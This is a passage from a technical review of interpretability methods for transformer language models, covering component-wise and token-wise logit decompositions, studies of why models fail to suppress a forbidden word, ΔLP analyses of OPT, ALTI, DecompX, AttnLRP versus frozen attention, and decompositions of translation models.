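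| Attention | −1.18 | −0.78 | 0.40 |

The feed-forward block accounts for 87% of the difference between the groups in this layer. Without the instruction, both components contributed nearly the same amounts in the two groups. This suggests that failures happen mainly because the last feed-forward block has a stronger effect and, to a lesser extent, because attention counteracts it less.

However, Rana's attributions are for the raw logit, without Chen and colleagues' correction, so part of the extra 2.77 may have gone to other candidate words as well. The block may also only be amplifying a difference that earlier components had already added to the stream.

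Rana tested causes by swapping activations between the two versions of 250 prompts, half successes and half failures. After a chosen layer, each swap replaced the hidden state at the position where the answer begins with its value from the plain version. Swaps at layers up to 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, swaps raised it by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 figure is less informative because the hidden state after the final layer fully determines the prediction. Swapping it must reproduce the plain version's answer, so 0.38 is the instruction's whole effect on these prompts.

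In failures, the swaps lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the instruction had made the word more likely. But Rana drew this sample evenly from five levels of pressure, while most failures occur at high pressure, where the instruction still reduced the probability somewhat. Swapping the attention output of a single layer never changed the probability by more than 0.10. Rana did not swap feed-forward outputs by themselves, so the evidence for their leading role comes only from attribution.

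### Attention to the instruction

Rana found almost no sign that the model fails because it pays too little attention to the instruction. Averaged over heads and layers, the answer position in high-pressure prompts gave 1.1% of its attention to the forbidden word in failures and 1.2% in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both groups, and the question received about 21%. Across all prompts, the forbidden word got more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

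This does not show that the input tokens contributed equally in the two groups. Attention mass, the total weight on a set of positions, is only one part of a token-wise split. The split also depends on the vectors that the weights multiply, the mixing of tokens at each source position, and what the feed-forward blocks do afterwards.

A head can even give a token a high attention weight while pushing the prediction away from it. In *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) studied how Llama-2-7B labelled film reviews "positive" or "negative" when given four labelled examples. Three of the five worst-performing heads attended most to the labels in those examples, and more to the correct label than to the wrong one in over 70% of cases. But the more these heads attended to "positive", the more they pushed the prediction away from it, with correlations between −0.89 and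 −0.97.

Averaging over heads can also hide a difference. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar task in Llama-2-7b-chat. The ten most important heads put an average of 19.6% of their attention on the forbidden word, while the remaining heads put 0.86% on it. The model has 1,024 heads, so the overall average is about 1.04%. If those ten heads had put no attention on the word, the overall average would have fallen by only 0.19 percentage points. Rana's averages could therefore be nearly the same in both groups even if a few decisive heads behaved very differently.

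Wang and colleagues also split the residual stream by component, dividing it at the last position into 1,057 parts: the embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 feed-forward blocks. They compared prompts that forbid the correct answer with prompts that forbid some other word. To score a component, they took its output from the first kind of prompt, inserted it into the sum for the second kind, and recomputed the final normalisation and the probability of the correct answer. This avoids holding the normalisation's denominator fixed, but still leaves out effects on later components. Inserting the 35 highest-ranked components together suppressed the answer as strongly as inserting all 1,057.

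Those 35 components were 28 heads and 7 feed-forward blocks, whereas Rana emphasises feed-forward blocks. These results need not conflict, because the two studies explain different contrasts in different models. Wang and colleagues looked for what suppresses a word when it is forbidden, and Rana looked for what distinguishes failed from successful suppression. Counting components also favours heads, because each feed-forward block counts as one component however many neurons it has. The 28 heads are under 3% of all heads, while the 7 blocks are 22% of all feed-forward blocks.

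### Large contributions and useful ones

A component can add a lot to a logit without helping the model answer correctly. Chang and colleagues tested this by treating each component as a classifier, using four models and eight classification tasks, with three or four labelled examples in the prompt. They computed the component's direct contribution to the logit of each possible label and took the label with the highest value as the component's prediction.

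On average, the best single component was more accurate than the full model in all four models, by 5.4 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, 4.5 in Llama-2-13B, 1.7 in Mistral-Instruct-7B and 0.7 in Llama-3-8B. On film reviews, the full Llama-2-7B model was right 75.8% of the time. Its best component was right 91.7% of the time and its worst 12.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Chang and colleagues used the test answers to pick the best of over a thousand components, so luck may have raised its score, but luck cannot explain the whole result. The component that did best on film reviews also scored 94.9% on a separate set of Yelp reviews, where the full Llama-2-7B scored 84.7%. The best component of a randomly initialised model reached only 55.2% on film reviews.

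Between 23% and 30% of components, depending on the model, gave the same label to every test example. Such a component may add a large amount to one label's logit, but its label carries no information about the example. Summing all the components gives these the same weight as informative ones. Chang and colleagues therefore learned a separate weight for each component from a few labelled examples. With 24 examples in total, this raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy to 69.8%, compared with 63.8% when all 24 went into the prompt.

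The direct contributions gave some indication of which components the model needs. Removing the 50 best components, about 5% of the total, cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy at sorting news stories from 70.0% to 26.8%, while removing the 50 worst raised it to 72.6%. Because the test removed 50 components at a time, it does not show how important any single one is. Later components can also compensate when an earlier one is missing.

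A push of +12.43 toward a word is harmful when the instruction forbids that word, but the same kind of push produces the right answer without the instruction. Whether a contribution helps therefore depends on the task, and the attribution does not take the task into account.

Large contributions can also cancel, as Elhage and colleagues suspected. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak and colleagues found cases in a four-layer transformer where certain heads consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. Direct logit attribution then credits the earlier heads for content that never reaches the output.

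### What the feed-forward blocks were responding to

Splitting by component shows that much of the push toward a forbidden word comes from the last feed-forward block, but not which input tokens caused it. In the Paris example, the block might be responding to "capital of France" in the question or to "Paris" in the instruction, and its total contribution could be +12.43 in either case.

Rana has some evidence for both explanations. The instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so naming the word sometimes seems to prompt the model to say it. In the 62 low-pressure failures, the probability rose by 0.41 on average. At high pressure, the word was already likely before the instruction, so the question seems the more likely cause. However, these results compare whole prompts and do not trace the feed-forward block's output to particular words.

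Wang and colleagues found an input to Llama-2 that wrongly triggered the suppressing components, but they had to look beyond the list of components and edit the prompt to find it. One head tended to attend to "California" even when another word was forbidden. They asked the model which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, forbade the word "floor", and described the assistant as "from California". The probability of the correct answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%.

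Chen and colleagues instead trace a feed-forward block's contribution backwards. Each neuron's input is a sum over the components that wrote to the stream earlier, so they divide the neuron's credit among those components and repeat the step until all of it reaches the embeddings. A similar method could estimate how much of the last block's push in Rana's prompts came from the question and how much from the instruction. If the push came from naming the word in the instruction, a phrase such as "do not mention any cities" might work better than "do not say Paris". If it came from the question, rewording the instruction would probably do little, and checking the output afterwards would be safer.

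## Splitting by token: which context words drive a prediction

When a language model predicts "groom", a token-wise split can estimate how much of that prediction came from "wedding" twenty words earlier. Oh and Schuler worked out such a split for models that predict text from left to right, and used it to study which kinds of words these models rely on. Their test model, with about 125 million parameters, was the smallest in OPT, a family of language models that Meta released openly.

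### One vector per token, carried to the logits

The token vectors $x_{i,k}^l$ pass through each layer by the frozen equations given earlier. The bias vector $b_i^l$ starts at zero, goes through the same operations and also collects every constant on the way, beginning with the learned shift $\beta$ in each normalisation:

$$\hat b_i = \frac{b_i^{l-1} - m(b_i^{l-1})}{s(x_i^{l-1})} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

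The heads average the bias vectors of their source positions with the same weights as before, and the attention block adds its own constant vector $c^l$:

$$b_i' = b_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \hat b_j + c^l$$

For the feed-forward block, let $\rho_i$ and $\tau_i$ be the slopes and intercepts of the neurons' tangent lines, $u_{i,k}$ a token's vector after attention, and a hat the frozen normalisation. The block's output then splits into

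$$F_{i,k} = W_{\text{out}}\big(\rho_i \odot W_{\text{in}}\, \hat u_{i,k}\big)$$

$$F_{i,b} = W_{\text{out}}\big(\rho_i \odot (W_{\text{in}}\, \hat b_i' + b_{\text{in}}) + \tau_i\big) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Only the second line contains constants and intercepts. After the last layer, the final normalisation and the output matrix turn each vector into a vector of logits:

$$z_i = \sum_{k \le i} z_{i,k} + z_{i,b}$$

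The vector $z_{i,k}$ has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, showing how token $k$ raised or lowered that word's score.

Keeping the parts separate for a full window of 2,048 tokens requires about 2.1 million token vectors per layer instead of 2,048. However, the calculation takes a single pass through the model, whereas deleting each word in turn would take one pass per word.

### The change in log probability

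To measure a token's importance for the next word $w$, Oh and Schuler subtract the token's logits, recompute the probabilities, and compare:

$$\Delta\text{LP}(w, k) = \log_2 \text{softmax}(z_i)_w - \log_2 \text{softmax}(z_i - z_{i,k})_w$$

Suppose there are only two candidates, "groom" with a logit of 4 and "bread" with a logit of 1, and "wedding" contributed 3 to the "groom" logit and 1 to the "bread" logit. Subtracting these contributions lowers the probability of "groom" from 0.95 to 0.73, so ΔLP is 0.38. If "wedding" had contributed 3 to both logits, ΔLP would be zero, but its share of the raw "groom" logit, such as the one *DePass* computes, would still be 3.

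Because log probabilities add up over a sequence, the ΔLP of a predicted word or phrase is the sum of its tokens' ΔLP values. One can also subtract several context tokens at once. A negative ΔLP means that the context token made the next word less likely. Oh and Schuler found negative values much less often than positive ones, saw no clear pattern in them, and concentrated on high values.

They call the split exact because its parts add up to the model's logits with no approximation error. This holds for any activation function that has a slope almost everywhere. ReLU has no slope at zero, but a neuron's input is almost never exactly zero. As in the two-token network, subtracting a word's part may still not predict the effect of deleting the word.

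### Collocation, syntax and coreference in OPT

Oh and Schuler first checked whether ΔLP duplicates older measures. They used two English corpora, one of *Wall Street Journal* articles (26 million token pairs) and one that also includes broadcasts, telephone conversations, weblogs and the Bible (163 million). In both, ΔLP correlated only weakly with average attention weights and with the size of gradients. The correlation with attention was strongest in the first layer, where each source position still holds only its own token. Gradients correlated somewhat better than attention, but they approach zero when a model is nearly certain of the next word, so they then understate the importance of the whole context.

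The main experiment used the mixed corpus, in which linguists have marked grammar and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). For each of 162,882 predicted words, Oh and Schuler found the context word with the highest ΔLP, then fitted a linear regression to these highest values. The baseline regression included the predicted word's position, its log probability and its distance from the context word. They then added four predictors one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the fit.

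Two of the four measure collocation, the tendency of words to occur together, by pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log_2 \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is zero if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and it rises by one each time that rate doubles. One version counts neighbouring words, and the other counts words in the same document. The remaining predictors record whether the two words are linked by a syntactic dependency, as an adjective is to its noun, and whether they belong to expressions that refer to the same thing.

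| Predictor, in order of addition | Coefficient | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| PMI of neighbouring words | 1.220 | 6,151 |
| PMI within documents | 1.286 | 3,195 |
| Syntactic dependency | 1.055 | 1,982 |
| Coreference | 0.123 | 26 |

Oh and Schuler conclude that OPT relies primarily on collocation, as when "medical" precedes "hospital", and then on syntactic dependency and coreference. The gains in fit support that order. But the predictors have the same scale, so their coefficients can be compared, and the coefficient for dependency is nearly as large as the one for collocation. Coreference probably holds for few of the word pairs, which limits how much it could improve the fit. The regression also includes only the most important context word for each prediction, so it explains why some of these words matter more than others, but not what distinguishes them from the rest of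 the context.

Oh and Schuler also measured how often the words with high ΔLP are the grammatically related ones. For each word in the newspaper corpus with $n$ syntactic relations to earlier words, they picked the $n$ words with the highest ΔLP from earlier in the sentence and counted how many were syntactically related to it. The table gives the percentage of correct picks for some of the relations.

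| Relation | Highest ΔLP | Random word | Average PMI of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectival modifier | 82.6 | 36.0 | 4.36 |
| Compound | 80.4 | 39.6 | 4.97 |
| Direct object | 70.4 | 22.0 | 0.91 |
| Nominal subject | 61.2 | 39.8 | 1.38 |
| Oblique noun | 52.5 | 24.3 | −0.68 |
| Determiner | 52.0 | 36.5 | 1.51 |
| All relations | 56.2 | 29.2 | 1.11 |

The two relations with the highest scores also have by far the strongest collocations. An average PMI of 4.97 means that the parts of a compound appear side by side roughly 31 times as often as they would by chance. Oh and Schuler infer that apparent sensitivity to syntax may really be sensitivity to collocation. Direct objects are an exception, with a high score and a low PMI. A random word is also an easy baseline to beat. Always guessing the previous word would probably do well on adjectives and compounds, whose partners are usually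 next to them.

For coreference, the context word with the highest ΔLP belonged to an earlier mention of the same entity 38.2% of the time, compared with 28.7% for a baseline that picks the most recent word with the same part of speech. The results differed sharply between names and pronouns. For singular proper nouns, ΔLP was correct in 61.2% of cases and the baseline in 23.2%, but for personal pronouns ΔLP was correct in only 26.6% and the baseline in 36.8%. In 68.8% of the mentions headed by a singular proper noun, the noun had already appeared in an earlier mention, so OPT could copy it. This suggests that OPT repeats names more than it tracks which mentions refer to the same entity, although results from a 125-million-parameter model are weak evidence about the much larger models in use today.

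### Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI

Researchers working on encoders, models such as BERT that read a text in both directions, came to the token-wise split by a different route. They began with attention weights. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, takes each layer's matrix of weights $A^l$, averages it with the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers:

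$$\hat A^l = 0.5\, A^l + 0.5\, I, \qquad R^L = \hat A^L \hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^1$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ of $R^L$ estimates how much of token $k$ ended up at position $i$. If there are two tokens and each always attends equally to both positions, each position keeps 75% of its own token after one layer and $0.75 \cdot 0.75 + 0.25 \cdot 0.25$, or 62.5%, after two.

Rollout takes no account of the vectors that the weights multiply. GlobEnc (2022), by four of the five people who later wrote *DecompX*, replaces the weights with the lengths of the vectors that each source position actually contributes, including the effect of the residual stream and the normalisations. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object that length ignores direction, and that a few entries with very large values can dominate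 it. Their method, ALTI, scores a source position by how close its contribution $T_j$ comes to the attention block's output $y_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_j \rVert_1)}{\sum_m \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_m \rVert_1)}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, let $y_i = (3, 1)$ be the sum of $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Dividing credit in proportion to Euclidean length would give the second vector 26%. ALTI gives it none because its $\ell_1$ distance from $y_i$ is 4, the same as the zero vector's.

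ALTI then multiplies the layers' scores as rollout does. To test the result, Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-ranked tokens, up to half the text, and recorded how far the probability of BERT's answer fell. On short excerpts from film reviews, the average fall was 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.317 for ALTI. ALTI also produced the largest fall on the three other datasets.

All three methods reduce a vector to a single number in every layer, which can hide cancellation. Suppose one token contributed $(3, 0)$ to one position and $(-3, 0)$ to another, and a later head averages the two. The token's contributions cancel, but scores based on length average to 3. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI leaves out the classifier, the final part of the network that turns BERT's hidden state into an answer. Its scores are therefore the same for every possible answer, and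 never negative.

### DecompX

*DecompX* avoids both problems by carrying whole vectors through all the layers, as Oh and Schuler do, and then through the classifier. This gives each token a positive or negative share of the score for each answer. Modarressi and colleagues tested it on versions of BERT fine-tuned for four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and detecting hate speech (HateXplain).

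The evaluation replaced the highest-ranked tokens with BERT's mask symbol and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell, averaged over different amounts of masking. The last three rows of the table show the results with one part of DecompX left out.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
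| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without constants | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward blocks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX outperformed every other method in the comparison on every task. The strongest gradient method overall was integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. DecompX was also good at finding the words that suffice for an answer. With only a tenth of the tokens left in place, accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.64% from 92.89%.

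Much of DecompX's lead comes from including the classifier. Without it, DecompX falls behind ALTI on two tasks and behind even plain GlobEnc on SST-2. The cleanest test of carrying vectors instead of numbers compares DecompX without the classifier to GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks. In that comparison, DecompX is ahead by 0.03 to 0.06 on three tasks and behind by 0.04 on SST-2, whereas including the classifier adds between 0.07 and 0.34.

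The classifier also gives the scores a sign, which helps a lot in this test. If BERT rates a review as positive despite the word "dull", masking "dull" makes BERT more confident. The rival methods all produced unsigned scores, so they could rank "dull" near the top, while DecompX ranks it last. With DecompX's ranking, BERT's average accuracy on SST-2 fell to 40.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the remaining words tended to favour the wrong answer. Modarressi and colleagues are right that an explanation of an answer should include the classifier, but their results are weaker evidence of how well the older methods trace the mixing of tokens inside the network.

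### Constants that belong to no token

A bias part leaves some of the prediction unexplained by the input. Modarressi and colleagues therefore divide every constant vector $b$ among the tokens, in proportion to

$$\omega_k = \frac{\lvert b \cdot p_k \rvert}{\sum_m \lvert b \cdot p_m \rvert}$$

where $p_k$ is token $k$'s part of the vector to which the network adds the constant. If $b = (0, 2)$ and two tokens have the parts $(1, 3)$ and $(4, -1)$, the dot products are 6 and −2, so the first token gets 75% of the constant and the second gets 25%. Because of the absolute values, a token whose part points against the constant still receives a share of it.

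This division has little effect on the masking results. Leaving out the constants gave slightly better scores on three tasks and a slightly worse one on QNLI. Modarressi and colleagues defend the division mainly because it makes the scores easier to read. In an example from MNLI, leaving out the constants kept the tokens in the same order but made it unclear which had supported the answer and which had opposed it. Separator symbols also received implausibly large scores.

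Keeping a separate bias part also helps avoid numerical problems. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that the softmax in attention behaves partly like a constant, because it gives each of $N$ positions a weight of $1/N$ even when every attention score is zero. In layer-wise relevance propagation, spreading this constant evenly over the inputs can assign credit to an input that is zero, and the next step divides by that zero. In one example, relevance scores between −4 and 4 grew to as much as $10^{15}$.

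The same method also leaves the share of ordinary constants unassigned, so its token scores add up to the logit only if all constants are zero. Arras and colleagues check their code by setting the constants to zero and testing whether the scores add up to the logit.

Position vectors pose a related problem. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) criticises existing relevance methods for overlooking them, which leaves out part of the total relevance. Oh and Schuler count a token's position vector as part of the token. This preserves the total but cannot show whether a word mattered because of its identity or its position.

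### Frozen attention

The most serious objection to the token-wise split is that it gives low scores to words that mainly change the attention weights, as "National" may have done in the "DAG" example. This matters for Oh and Schuler's conclusion about syntax because grammatical cues might determine which noun a head attends to, and ΔLP would give the noun a high score but not the cues. A similar effect might explain the low score for pronouns.

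Achtibat and colleagues make this objection to the version of relevance propagation that freezes attention, known as CP-LRP. AttnLRP instead divides credit equally between the two factors of every product. Half of the credit for a head's output goes to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. With $y_j$ for the score of source position $j$ before the softmax and $R(a_j)$ for the credit that reached its weight $a_j$, the softmax passes on

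$$R(y_j) = y_j \Big( R(a_j) - a_j \sum_m R(a_m) \Big)$$

AttnLRP then splits the result equally between the queries and keys. Suppose a head gives scores of 2 and 0 to two source positions, so that their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the values there contribute 3 and 1 to the logit before weighting. The head then contributes 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76. AttnLRP assigns half of this, 1.38, to the values and half to the attention weights. Only 0.21 of the attention weights' share reaches the queries and keys, and the other 1.17 goes to the softmax's bias term. AttnLRP thus gives some credit for steering attention but leaves more of the logit unassigned.

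Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP by removing tokens from most to least relevant and in the opposite order, then measuring the area between the resulting curves. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on next-word prediction in Wikipedia, against 1.72 and 7.85 for CP-LRP. They also tested whether the top-ranked token lay in the passage that answered a question. For Mixtral 8x7b, it did in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP, while for Flan-T5-XL the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap to Mixtral's extra operations, which are gated neurons and a softmax used to choose between subnetworks. Flan-T5-XL has only standard attention layers, so the gain from unfreezing attention may be modest.

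In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) defend freezing. They masked one token at a time in BERT and correlated the resulting changes in the logit with each method's scores. They also measured the area between the two removal curves. SST contains short film-review excerpts, and IMDB contains full reviews.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Area, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Area, IMDB |
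|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP (frozen attention) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Masking one token at a time | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Freezing attention gives better predictions of single removals, even though attention is free to change when BERT runs without a token. You and colleagues suggest that the softmax rule is the cause. It uses the slope at the current scores, which can be a poor guide to what happens when a token disappears completely. Ignoring the effect on attention may therefore be less harmful than estimating it badly. Freezing attention helped most in the middle and later layers.

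You et al. also show that splitting a product's credit equally between its factors can make scores depend on how the same function is written. For example, in $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$, multiplying the first two numbers first gives them credits of 6 each and leaves 12 for the third, while multiplying the last two first gives credits of 12, 6 and 6. AttnLRP's scores for two equivalent image classifiers, which used a simplified attention without softmax, correlated at only 0.79. A real transformer has a softmax between attention's two products, so they can't be reordered in the same way, and it is unclear how large the problem is there.

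Chen and colleagues use another rule to credit queries and keys, giving a third of the credit to each of the query, key and value paths. Different ways of tracing attention therefore disagree with each other, so choosing to trace attention rather than freeze it still leaves a choice of rule.

### Masked words and known answers

Masking tests have their own weakness. A model may respond oddly to a text with missing words just because it has never seen such text, and a drop in confidence is then weak evidence that those words mattered. Modarressi and colleagues use BERT's mask symbol instead of deleting tokens because BERT saw that symbol in training. This helps with light masking, but heavily masked text is still unfamiliar to BERT because its training hid only about 15% of the tokens. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use two removal orders partly to address it, since damage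 that any missing word would cause affects both curves.

Removing words one at a time keeps the text closer to normal but misses their combined effects. Modarressi and colleagues note that deleting either adjective from "The movie was great and amusing" may leave the sentiment unchanged, so both look unimportant. Results from You and colleagues suggest that this happens often in long texts. On IMDB, ranking tokens by their true individual effects gave an area of 3.14, less than half the area either relevance method achieved. A method can therefore do well on one kind of masking test and poorly on the other, and neither result shows which method is more faithful in general.

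Arras and colleagues avoid altered inputs by choosing a task where the relevant word is known. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys". They collected 29,000 natural sentences, divided the logit difference between the singular and plural verb among the input tokens, and checked whether the subject was one of the two highest-scoring tokens. They tested the two relevance methods and ALTI-Logit, which combines both kinds of split. ALTI-Logit splits the final hidden state by component and traces the attention outputs back to input tokens with frozen weights, but leaves the feed-forward outputs undivided. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which each method found the subject.

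| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit (frozen) | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP (frozen) | 68.8 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient size | 77.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

Frozen attention works better on GPT-2, and AttnLRP works better on BERT and Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models consist of mostly similar parts. They also treat the subject as the correct answer, although the model could sometimes get the grammatical number from another word, such as "these". Incorrect labels can change scores substantially. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb, and ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on it with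 GPT-2 Small. On the corrected sentences, it scored 0.81 by the same measure, which rewards ranking the subject near the top.

None of these comparisons included ΔLP. One could test it by deleting words from OPT's context, running the model again, and checking whether the log probabilities change as the split predicts. If grammatical cues ranked higher once attention could readjust, collocation's lead over syntax would be partly an artefact of freezing attention.

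## Translation models measured with both splits

The studies of BERT and OPT each used a single split on a different model, so differences between their conclusions could come from the split or the model. In *Why bother with geometry?*, Mickus and Vázquez (2023) applied both splits to the same hidden states from models that translate into English. They asked whether the lengths and directions of the parts reflect translation quality, and whether models trained the same way end up with similar parts.

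In these models, an encoder reads the source text, here a Russian sentence, and produces one vector per token. A decoder then writes the English translation, called the target text, from left to right. Each decoder layer has three blocks, in this order: target attention, which reads the positions of the target text so far; source attention, which reads the encoder's vectors; and a feed-forward block. Mickus and Vázquez split the decoder's hidden states. Their decoders have six layers, and therefore 18 blocks, and normalise after every addition, as BERT does.

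### Six models

The training data came from the Tatoeba Challenge, a large collection of sentences paired with translations. Mickus and Vázquez took up to 5 million pairs for each source language.

| Model | Source languages | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| s0, s1 and s2 | Russian | 5 million |
| Slavic | Slavic languages, including Russian | 33 million |
| Indo-European | Indo-European languages, including Russian | 58 million |
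| Multilingual | All of the above and many others | 76 million |

The models s0, s1 and s2 had the same data and settings and differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting weights. Each of the six models trained for 72 hours, and the researchers saved a copy, or checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. They tested all the models on the same 19,425 pairs of Russian and English sentences. Russian makes up only about 7% of the multilingual model's data, so the three Russian models should resemble each other more than they resemble it.

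### Two meanings of "target"

The component-wise split extends the four-term split of BERT by giving each kind of attention its own part:

$$x^L = x_{\text{in}} + x_{\text{target att}} + x_{\text{source att}} + x_{\text{ff}} + x_{\text{bias}}$$

The token-wise split uses Oh and Schuler's frozen recursion but groups the tokens by side:

$$x^L = x_{\text{source}} + x_{\text{target}} + x_{\text{bias}}$$

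At the bottom of the decoder, the target part is the embedding of the current English token and the source part is zero. Ignoring constants, each block then adds to the two parts as follows.

| Block | Adds to the source part | Adds to the target part |
|---|---|---|
| Target attention | The source parts of the positions it reads, weighted by attention | The target parts of the same positions, weighted by attention |
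| Source attention | Its whole output | Nothing |
| Feed-forward | The source part, passed through the frozen slopes | The target part, passed through the frozen slopes |

Mickus and Vázquez use the letter t for a different part in each split. In the component-wise split, t is everything that target attention added to the hidden state, while in the token-wise split it is everything that originally came from target tokens, whichever block added it.

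An example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how far the two splits can diverge. It uses a decoder position that has an embedding of 2 and reads only itself, with no normalisation and no constants. In the first layer, target attention adds 1 (half of what it reads), source attention adds 3, and the feed-forward block adds 3 (half of its input of 6), which brings the total to 9. In the second layer, target attention adds a third of that total, or 3, and the example ends at 12.

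| Component | From target tokens | From source tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Target attention | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Source attention | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Feed-forward | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

"Target" is 4 in the component-wise split and 6 in the token-wise split. More than a third of what target attention wrote came from the Russian sentence, because the first layer had already added information from it to the position that the second layer read. Target tokens also reached the hidden state through the embedding and the feed-forward block.

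The bias parts also differ between the two splits. The constants that a feed-forward block adds before its activation function belong to the feed-forward part in the component-wise split, but to the bias part in the token-wise split, along with the intercepts of the tangent lines. Both bias parts contain the means that the normalisations subtract, as in the BERT study.

Because the token-wise split freezes attention weights, the English words so far get no credit for steering source attention toward particular Russian words.

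### Norm ratio and cosine

Mickus and Vázquez reduce each part $p$ of a hidden state $x$ to two numbers, its relative length and the cosine of the angle between it and the whole:

$$\text{nr}(p, x) = \frac{\lVert p \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad \cos(p, x) = \frac{p \cdot x}{\lVert p \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert}$$

Their product is the importance measure $\mu$ from the BERT study. Separating the two factors distinguishes a long part that is nearly at right angles to the hidden state from a short one that points straight along it. The two-token ReLU network from earlier, whose hidden state is $(4,\ 1.5)$, gives these values:

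| Part | Norm ratio | Cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Attention head | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Neuron | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Token 1 | 3.04 | 0.94 | 2.85 |
| Token 2 | 2.14 | −0.87 | −1.85 |

Unlike the products, the norm ratios do not add up to 1. The two tokens' parts are each more than twice as long as the hidden state, because they mostly cancel when added.

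Rotating the whole vector space or multiplying every vector by the same number changes neither measure, so an arbitrary rotation cannot explain a difference between two seeds.

### Forced decoding and beam search

In forced decoding, a translation model predicts each word from the preceding words of a human reference translation, even where its own predictions differed. In beam search, it predicts from the words it has already generated and keeps several candidate translations at once. Mickus and Vázquez expected the two methods to produce different hidden states, since only forced decoding gives the model a correct translation to work from.

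Mickus and Vázquez averaged each measure over the test set for every checkpoint, once under each decoding procedure, and then correlated the two series of averages. They made 96 comparisons, one for each combination of eight parts, two measures and six models. In all of them, the rank correlation exceeded 0.986 and the linear correlation exceeded 0.901. Only seven linear correlations were below 0.99, and six of those were for the input part. They conclude that the splits are invariant to the decoding procedure.

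That is too strong, because a correlation shows that two series rise and fall together, not that their values are equal. If the source part were 5% longer under beam search at every checkpoint, the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation is also not very surprising, since the measures change as a model trains and both series follow the same training run.

In an earlier study, *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the credit for each prediction of an English-to-French model between source and target tokens. They counted only positive contributions and set the total to 1. The source had a larger share when the model read its own translation so far than when it read the reference, and the credit was concentrated on fewer source words. Voita and colleagues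 suggest that the model's own translations are simpler and therefore easier to continue. The source share fell sharply when they gave the model an unrelated French sentence to continue, even if the model had read only one wrong token.

The two results are compatible. A gap between reference and model-written text can exist at every checkpoint without lowering the correlation between checkpoints.

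### Correlation with translation quality

Mickus and Vázquez used three automatic scores for translation quality. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, chrF++ counts mainly shared character sequences, and COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. They sampled pairs of checkpoints, computed how much the quality score and each measure differed within a pair, and correlated the two sets of differences.

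Over the whole test set, the correlations were mostly high, so the parts change as a model gets better. High correlations are easy to get here, because a barely trained model differs from a good one in almost every respect. Mickus and Vázquez call the difference in geometry between successful and unsuccessful models "mostly trivial".

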